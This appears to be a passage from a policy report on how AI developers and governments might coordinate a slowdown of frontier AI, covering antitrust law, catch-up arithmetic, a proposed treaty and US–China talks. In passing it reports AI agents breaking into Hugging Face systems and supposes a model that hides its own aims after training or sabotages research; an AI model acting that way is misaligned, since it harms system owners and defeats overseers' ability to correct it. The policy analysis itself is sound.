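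Developers could also point to a 1984 case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason, even though the colleges had restricted output, because sports teams must agree on some rules to have a game to sell. This precedent seems of limited help because AI companies already sell models without agreeing to pause, and the colleges lost their case. Developers might do better to argue that shared tests benefit competition by giving customers more reliable products, though this argument is stronger for tests than for a halt in training.

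### The waiver dispute

In his September essay, Amodei said that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, takes these conversations to mean talks about joint limits on the pace of development. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today.

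They may both be right, since Lehane was talking about safety work and Amodei about pace. The three companies can probably compare tests under existing law, but that doesn't mean they could agree to obey the capability thresholds OpenAI proposed in November.

Officials have also been reassuring about safety work. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing rules could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Neither statement settles whether a joint pause would be legitimate.

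Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after Amodei's essay appeared, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

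The case looks weak on the facts, because praising a proposal does not commit anyone to carrying it out. Even Altman promised only to admit evaluators, not to slow down. But a weak case can still take years to defend. It also gives executives a reason to say less about what they would do if others held back, which is what a developer in an assurance game needs to know.

### Ways to make cooperation legal

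Existing law and current proposals offer several ways to reduce the risk:

| Remedy | Would it cover incident reports and common tests? | Would it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Advance review | Yes, but slowly | If the agency approved | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Often, if there is a contract | Probably not | Partly, by reducing damages |
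| Defense Production Act | If the government sponsored it | If the government sponsored it | Yes, as a defence |
| Proposed Schiff–Banks exemption | Yes, for listed risks | Yes, for listed risks | Yes, as a defence |

From 2000 until December 2024, the US Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on how they would judge joint projects between competitors. These included "safety zones" for projects that were very unlikely to harm competition. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Leading developers would have had trouble qualifying. If only the five leading companies counted, no more than two could have joined a research project, because three had to remain outside it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them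 outdated, which left companies with even less guidance.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into what should replace their old guidelines. The inquiry covers collaboration between competitors in general, but several organisations used it to ask for advice on AI safety. Comments closed in May, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department was later reported to be considering updated guidance, and antitrust experts were still calling for it in mid-November. New guidelines could describe when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason, but they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and a later administration could change them.

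A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both procedures often take months, which Just Security considers too slow for urgent safety work. They would work better for an agreement to pause if developers drafted it well before they needed it. Customers could still sue even if the agreement were approved.

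The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research more protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and partners that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, they would owe $500 million instead of $1.5 billion. But this protection requires a contract, so it would not suit researchers who want to warn a rival about a fault the day they find it. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses with specific safety triggers, a time limit and a process for review.

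The Act also protects organisations that develop standards, which might help the body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning. But this protection covers only the organisation, so it would not protect the participating companies if they used a standard to agree on a slowdown.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions threaten national defence. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It could perhaps sponsor cooperation against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but a slowdown would be harder to justify under a law whose main purpose is to secure supplies. A slowdown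 would also need the support of a president who has described warnings about AI as hoaxes.

The proposal that best fits a joint pause is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced in July. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to deal with listed risks. The risks include help with biological weapons, substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers. The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies sharing information about cyberattacks. That law came 20 months after the agencies' guidance on the subject, which is a long time in AI development.

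According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. In late November, lawmakers were still arguing over what else to add to that bill. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress takes over in January will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That may help the exemption bill, since two of its four sponsors are Democrats, but the party has also promised to investigate AI companies.

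An American exemption would not protect developers from European law. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. A pause by all the leading developers would have difficulty meeting the last condition. A separate EU exemption for joint research generally doesn't cover agreements to limit output.

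### Would an exemption protect a cartel?

The AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This goes well beyond permission for a few conversations, and some critics think the companies are asking for legal protection against competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be protecting their position from newcomers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among some lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

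Developers could abuse an exemption in several ways. They could make a pause last longer than safety required, because each would save money during it. They could agree not to undercut one another's prices and say they needed the income for safety research. Or they could write a release standard that their own models passed easily and a newcomer's did not.

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon have to consider many other social aims.

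Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill point to its safeguards. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to deal with a listed risk. It would need internal controls to stop staff from using shared information for other purposes. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before taking part in a coordinated delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law. A court could stop even a delay made in good faith if the delay was likely to increase the danger.

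Just Security's contributors, who helped to develop the proposal, conclude that abuse would be highly unlikely. That seems fair for price fixing, which has no obvious connection with safety, but less convincing for delays. A delay made for safety looks much like one made for profit, so a court would have to work out the companies' reasons. The rule that safety must be the only purpose could also catch honest developers, since almost any pause saves money and a plaintiff could argue that this was part of the reason. The rule might therefore deter the pauses it was meant to permit, but loosening it would make abuse easier.

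A better safeguard might be to have outside evaluators decide, by published criteria, when a pause begins and ends, so that the companies could not easily prolong it for profit. It would also help if the agreement bound only its members, because they would then lose customers to other developers if a pause went on needlessly. If the agreement also kept outsiders from catching up, the members would have less reason to end the pause. Developers may want to restrict outsiders for the sake of safety, but doing so would make their agreement look much more like a cartel.

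## What happens if developers outside the group carry on?

Developers that stay out of an agreement to slow down can keep working until they catch up with its members. The members must then speed up again or let less cautious companies build the most capable AI. The time an agreement gains therefore depends on how far ahead its members are when it begins and how fast outsiders move.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

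The group's lead depends on who joins. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down without Meta and SpaceXAI, the companies closest behind them would be other American ones. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Measured against a similar trend line, the models of SpaceXAI (then called xAI) were only a month behind in July 2025, though at their worst they have been almost a year behind. An agreement that left out OpenAI or Anthropic would start with hardly any lead. This autumn, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart on the index, which is less than two months' progress.

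If all five American companies joined, the nearest outsiders would probably be Chinese. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run or modify them. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. But at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months' progress.

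Estimates of how far a rival trails the leader differ partly because developers release models at intervals, so a rival's score seldom matches that of an earlier model exactly. Suppose that on 1 January the leader releases a model that scores 50, and on 1 July one that scores 60. On 1 August a rival releases a model that scores 55. The rival is seven months behind the last model it beats, but only one month behind the first model that beats it. A straight line between the leader's two models reaches 55 at the start of April, which makes the gap four months. The blogger scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the third.

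yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts from the first closed model that scored at least as well, which tends to give a low figure. By this method GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June. Yet it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index when the best closed model scored 60.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on hacking ability. Stanford University's AI Index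 found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), but that percentage is hard to convert into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

All these estimates compare publicly available models. The leaders keep some models private for months, so their real lead may be larger, unless the developers behind them do the same. If all five American companies joined an agreement, seven months would be a reasonable guess at their lead, but the true figure could be half or double that.

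### How much time does a lead buy?

Suppose the group leads by L months. It slows to a fraction v of full speed, while outsiders move at a fraction w, with w above v. Each month, outsiders gain w − v months' worth of progress on the group, so they draw level after L/(w − v) months. During each of those months the frontier falls 1 − v months further behind where it would have been. By the time outsiders draw level, the total delay is

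L(1 − v)/(w − v).

If outsiders keep working at full speed, w = 1 and the delay equals L, however slowly the group moves. For example, if a group with a six-month lead stops completely, outsiders catch it after six months. If it works at quarter speed, they need eight months, but by then the group has done two months' work, so the delay is again six months. To gain more than its lead, the group needs outsiders to slow down too. This is the delay in months for a lead of six months:

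| Group's speed | Outsiders at full speed | Outsiders at three-quarter speed | Outsiders at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Quarter speed | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Half speed | 6 | 12 | They never catch up |

When outsiders are slower, a partial slowdown gains more time in total than a complete stop, but it takes longer. If outsiders move at half speed, a group that stops gains 12 months in the first year. A group that slows to quarter speed gains 18 months over two years, but only nine in the first year.

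Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead is too short for that if outsiders continue at full speed. A group moving at quarter speed would gain a year only if outsiders moved at no more than about 69 per cent of full speed, and two years only if outsiders stayed below half speed.

The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant, that outsiders' speed doesn't depend on the group's, and that the group uses up its whole lead. A cautious group would probably speed up before its lead ran out. If it kept two months of a six-month lead in reserve, it would gain only four months against outsiders at full speed. Recursive self-improvement would break the assumption of constant speeds, because outsiders could accelerate as their own models began to help with research. The delay is also useful only if the group spends it on safety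 work that outsiders will adopt. Otherwise the outsiders will build the same dangerous system a few months later.

### What sets the outsiders' speed?

Governments have tried hardest to control outsiders' supply of chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, a second-tier model that requires a licence. They have ordered few while China builds up its own chip industry, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks that industry is "probably many years behind". But he belongs to the government that set the limits, so he has a reason to say they work, and the low orders could also mean that Chinese developers get computing power elsewhere. President Trump acknowledged the main drawback, which is that China will make its own chips if the United States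 doesn't sell it any, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Chinese developers can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a rule the bureau issued in November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of how the data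 centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule should slow Chinese developers that depend on rented chips, but a developer might get around it by renting just under the limit from each of several unconnected sites, because the limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones. WilmerHale also notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. That could help anyone who challenged the rule in court.

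Theft would reduce the lead. An outsider that stole the weights of the leader's newest model would catch up immediately, and one that stole a two-month-old model would cut the lead to two months. All the calculations above therefore depend on how well the members protect their models from theft.

Outsiders also move faster by copying. They read published research, hire people who know unpublished methods, and train their own models on the answers of better ones. If the leaders slow down, outsiders have less to copy. Suppose half of an outsider's full speed comes from its own work and half from copying the leaders, and the copying half falls in proportion to the leaders' speed, v. The outsider's speed is then w = 0.5 + 0.5v. With v = 0.25 and a six-month lead, the outsider moves at 0.625 of full speed and needs 16 months to draw level, so the delay is 12 months. In general, the delay is the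 lead, L, divided by the share of the outsider's full speed that comes from its own work. The effect would not be immediate, because an outsider months behind still has plenty to copy.

### Slowing outsiders or winning them over

The leading developers could slow outsiders by making their work harder to copy. Better security is the easiest way, since each company can protect its own model weights without an agreement or anyone's permission. Keeping new training methods secret would help too, but some safety research also makes models more capable, so a developer that wants to share the safety benefits may have to share the capability gains too.

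Restricting access to models has greater drawbacks. When Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, competitors could not train on its answers, but Anthropic also gave up sales. If several leaders agreed to refuse service to a smaller rival, they would also invite accusations of running a cartel. None of these measures affects open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Even a developer that later joins the agreement can't take back the models it has released.

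Another approach is to give outsiders reasons to join. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, in order to encourage a race to the top. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he also says this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A group that slows down may therefore lose some of its influence just when it needs others to follow.

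Money might persuade some companies. If an outsider thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of overtaking the leaders and taking all the profits, a guaranteed 15 per cent of the leaders' profits is worth more to it, even if it ignores the danger. The group could also offer access to its best models, which would be better than anything a developer seven months behind could build itself. But access would make the models easier to copy, and a government that wants its own AI for military reasons may not care about profits.

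### A treaty to bind everyone

US law could bind American companies that refused to join, but not Chinese ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to bind both. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused as well, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. By the formula above, adding China could make the delay about four times as long, even if everyone else carried on at full speed.

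The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ maximum. People could keep using existing models.

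To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and monitor their use. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the November export rule, a Chinese company can still rent 750 chips at one site, which would need about 39 days. That limit may slow a developer working at the frontier, but it is far too loose for a ban like MIRI's.

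Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues suggest finding those already sold by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. They reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring. Some countries already collect relevant information for other reasons. Malaysia, for example, will require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

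The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would let developers do more within its limits on computing power. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, then in just over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no approval, could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was by one estimate worth about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used no new methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the research ban seems the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a government can hide a few dozen researchers much more easily than a large data centre.

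Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025. They wanted the halt to come before AI could substantially automate AI research, because after that a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR estimates that AI use accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's work. A treaty signed now might therefore need to limit what developers do with models they already have, which would be more intrusive and harder to check.

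The treaty's supporters concede that it would mean forgoing some of AI's benefits, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and giving governments powers they could abuse. On the last point, they argue that a private company that built aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. The halt could last decades. Countries that broke it would face sanctions first and then stronger measures, which raises the separate question of using force to prevent AI development. The plan is much more demanding than the pacing that AI companies discuss. Its supporters admit that it lacks political backing, so they suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust.

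### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments took a small step of this kind in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

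Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

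Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue partly to share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). After the trip, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

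Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this promise, and Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Even if both sides kept the promise, it would limit how armies use AI but not how capable AI becomes.

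None of these agreements slows a Chinese or American developer, so none changes how much delay a group of companies could achieve. They may still make a later agreement easier. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. But he thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The promise of joint guardrails would do more if it led to rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

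### Would China stop?

Many people doubt that China would agree to slow down and keep its word. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that the leading powers would not trust one another enough to stop and would not want to show foreign inspectors their most advanced technology. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat for military and commercial advantage. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, nobody could force it to comply. The group also rejects the idea that recursive self-improvement would produce an all-powerful system, so it sees less to gain from a pause.

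China's position in the race gives it another reason to refuse. McGuire thinks China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. If both countries slowed to quarter speed, China would need 28 months instead of seven to reach today's American level. The slowdown would make China safer from an AI catastrophe but keep it behind for much longer. If the United States waited for China to catch up before both slowed down, it would give up an advantage that Amodei considers essential, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

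The main reply is that China shares the danger. A system that escaped human control would threaten Chinese people wherever it was developed, and China's leaders have their own reasons to fear a technology they can't control. If they consider the danger large enough, they may be in an assurance game with the United States. Each country could also punish cheating by going back to full speed, even if it couldn't force the other to comply. As with companies, this would deter cheating only if the other side discovered it before the cheater gained a decisive advantage.

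Xi's call for human control fits this reply, but it was easy to make and didn't commit China to any limit. His government also has reason to doubt American intentions. The United States issued its rule on rented chips only days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected. The rule may lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more time to slow down safely. But it also encourages China to make chips that the United States can't track, and could lead the Chinese government to suspect that any joint slowdown was another way to keep China behind.

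The governments could try to trade one concern against the other. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries joining their proposed treaty could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States might, for example, let China buy better chips if inspectors could monitor the chips and China accepted the same limits on training as American developers. Such a deal would be hard to reach while both countries are trying to win the race. But neither has publicly offered to slow down if the other does, so the claim that China would refuse remains a prediction.

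## Could they persuade governments to bind everyone in time?

Governments, unlike developers, can sign a treaty with China or compel an unwilling rival to slow down. The leading developers could therefore press governments, above all the US government, for rules that apply to everyone. They would have to succeed before AI became too dangerous for the rules to help.

### Why ask to be regulated?

A law would suit a developer that wants to slow down but doesn't trust its rivals to do the same, even though companies often resist regulation. In the earlier game, a developer gets 4 if all hold back, 2 if it races along with others and 0 if it holds back alone. If racing alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a law then imposes a penalty of 3 for racing and the authorities catch half of offenders, the expected penalty is 1.5. Racing alone is now worth 3.5, less than the 4 from holding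 back with the others. Racing when others race is worth 0.5, still better than the 0 from holding back alone. The law has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so developers that trust one another enough will hold back. If the authorities caught every offender, each developer would do better to hold back whatever it expected of the others.

A law would also make caution less of a disadvantage, because every rival would have to spend the same extra months on tests. According to Diario TI, Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

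An American law would not bind Chinese developers. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. That is about as long as the shorter delay Amodei hopes for.

### Legislatures are slow

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which regulates company accounts, about eight months after the energy firm Enron went bankrupt in 2001. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates banks, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. After a law passes, an agency usually has to write detailed rules, which often takes one or two years, and companies can challenge those rules in court. If Congress had reacted to the July attack on Hugging Face as fast as it did to Enron, and an agency had then needed only a year, the rules would take effect in March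 2028.

That could be too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, and its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all want the government to try a moderate version so that it learns how.

Congress can move faster when it is frightened, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But an AI disaster bad enough to frighten Congress that much might also be impossible to reverse, so developers would need to persuade it on weaker evidence. If they couldn't, they could at least have a draft bill ready for the next serious incident. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow, according to The Indian Express.

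### What might move a government?

The developers' greatest advantage is that they know what their models can do months before anyone else. Evidence about particular models has already moved the Trump administration to act within weeks. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay its full release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Developers could therefore show officials their unreleased models instead of just warning about them. But seeing a powerful model may make an official want the country to have a better one sooner.

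Joint statements are easier to make. The largest so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request for tools to slow automated AI development, which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The blogger Zvi counted 1,224 signatures a day later (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Besides Pachocki and Kaplan, the signatories included Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

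Support varied between companies. By one count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was notably absent. A government could reasonably conclude that many senior researchers were worried, but not that the industry was united.

The signatories also wanted different things. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. They could all sign the letter because they were asking only for the option to slow down.

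Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's break-ins or the end of humanity, and that security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Zvi agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was worth accepting to get so many signatures. The ambiguity may have weakened the letter considerably, because a government could agree with all of it without taking any specific action.

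Six weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The letter had asked for tools that would let several countries slow down together. Bessent's remark was not an answer to it, but it shows how easily officials can hear a request to prepare as a request to stop.

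Employees could also threaten to leave. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but stayed. One resignation makes news for a few days, but if the 546 Anthropic employees in the count above threatened to leave together, the company would have to listen, because so few people can do their jobs. They would have far less power over the government, though, and a company that lost its most worried employees might become less careful.

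### What if one company stopped?

A company that gives up something valuable is easier to believe. Anthropic has delayed models by weeks or months, but if it stopped training new ones altogether and explained only that its safety methods were inadequate, officials would have nothing specific to act on and investors would look for a hidden motive. Rivals could say that their own methods were better. Those rivals would soon have better models, and Anthropic might no longer be able to afford the computing power for its safety research.

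The pause might achieve more if Anthropic could show the danger that prompted it. For example, its newest model might pursue aims of its own, and training the model to stop might only teach it to hide them. Anthropic could give outside testers, such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, enough access to reproduce the fault. If the testers found the same fault in OpenAI's and Google's models, those companies could hardly dismiss it as Anthropic's mistake. Anthropic could then take a demonstration and a draft bill to Congress.

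Even this might come too late. Anthropic would probably spend weeks trying to fix the model first, since a fix would set it back much less than a pause. By the time it was sure that nothing worked, it would have a smaller lead to give up. Publishing the evidence might also help others build an equally dangerous model.

Whether dropping out is worthwhile depends on how much more dangerous the race would be without Anthropic. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if Anthropic stays in, 22 per cent if it drops out and no law follows, and 10 per cent if its departure leads to a binding law. Dropping out then reduces the expected risk if it has more than a one-in-six chance of producing the law. If the other developers were so careless that the risk without Anthropic or a law would be 30 per cent, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Before dropping out, a company that thinks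 it is much safer than its rivals will therefore want to be more confident that the government will pass a law.

The White House responded to the summer's break-ins with a voluntary accord. This gives some idea of how the government would react to a warning from developers, which would be weaker evidence than the break-ins were.

Developers could approach the government together so that none has to go first alone. Each chief executive could tell a trusted third party in confidence whether the company was worried enough to discuss a pause, and the third party would reveal the answers only if at least two said yes. Those companies could then go to the government jointly. This would require little sacrifice, though antitrust lawyers would want to approve it first.

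### What should the law require?

Amodei calls his essay of 30 November an early outline of possible legislation. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier and has five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks when they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
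3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei compares the compulsory wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait of about nine months. If a company finished a new model every three months, Amodei's 90 days would keep the models used in its AI research about one generation behind its best model, while nine months would keep them three behind. The longer wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims.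 People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly could accept either wait, since it would do little harm if they were right. Both rules would need a firm definition of when training ends, or a company could declare a model finished to start the wait and then keep improving it.

OpenAI also wants governments to set the rules, and published a plan in June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But the two companies differ over how much power the government should have:

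| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When would the government or licensed outsiders assess a model? | Before release, with powers over training and internal use too | Before release, with periodic reviews of the company's internal use |
| Could an agency stop it? | Yes | No, according to the June plan |
| What would limit self-improvement? | A compulsory wait, and capability thresholds | Capability thresholds, with no values yet |
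| Could states set stricter rules? | Yes, in most areas | Not on frontier safety |
| Would a company that followed the rules still be liable for harm? | Yes, if it failed to take reasonable care | Yes, with no blanket exemption |

In OpenAI's June plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but developers would decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release their models without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could test only two models at once, and each test took the full time allowed, two of the four leading models released within eight days in July could have gone on sale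 untested.

OpenAI's June plan is hard to reconcile with its November proposal that developers *must* demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a threshold. Such a rule needs someone with the authority to refuse permission and a penalty for ignoring a refusal, and OpenAI has proposed neither, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### What have governments done?

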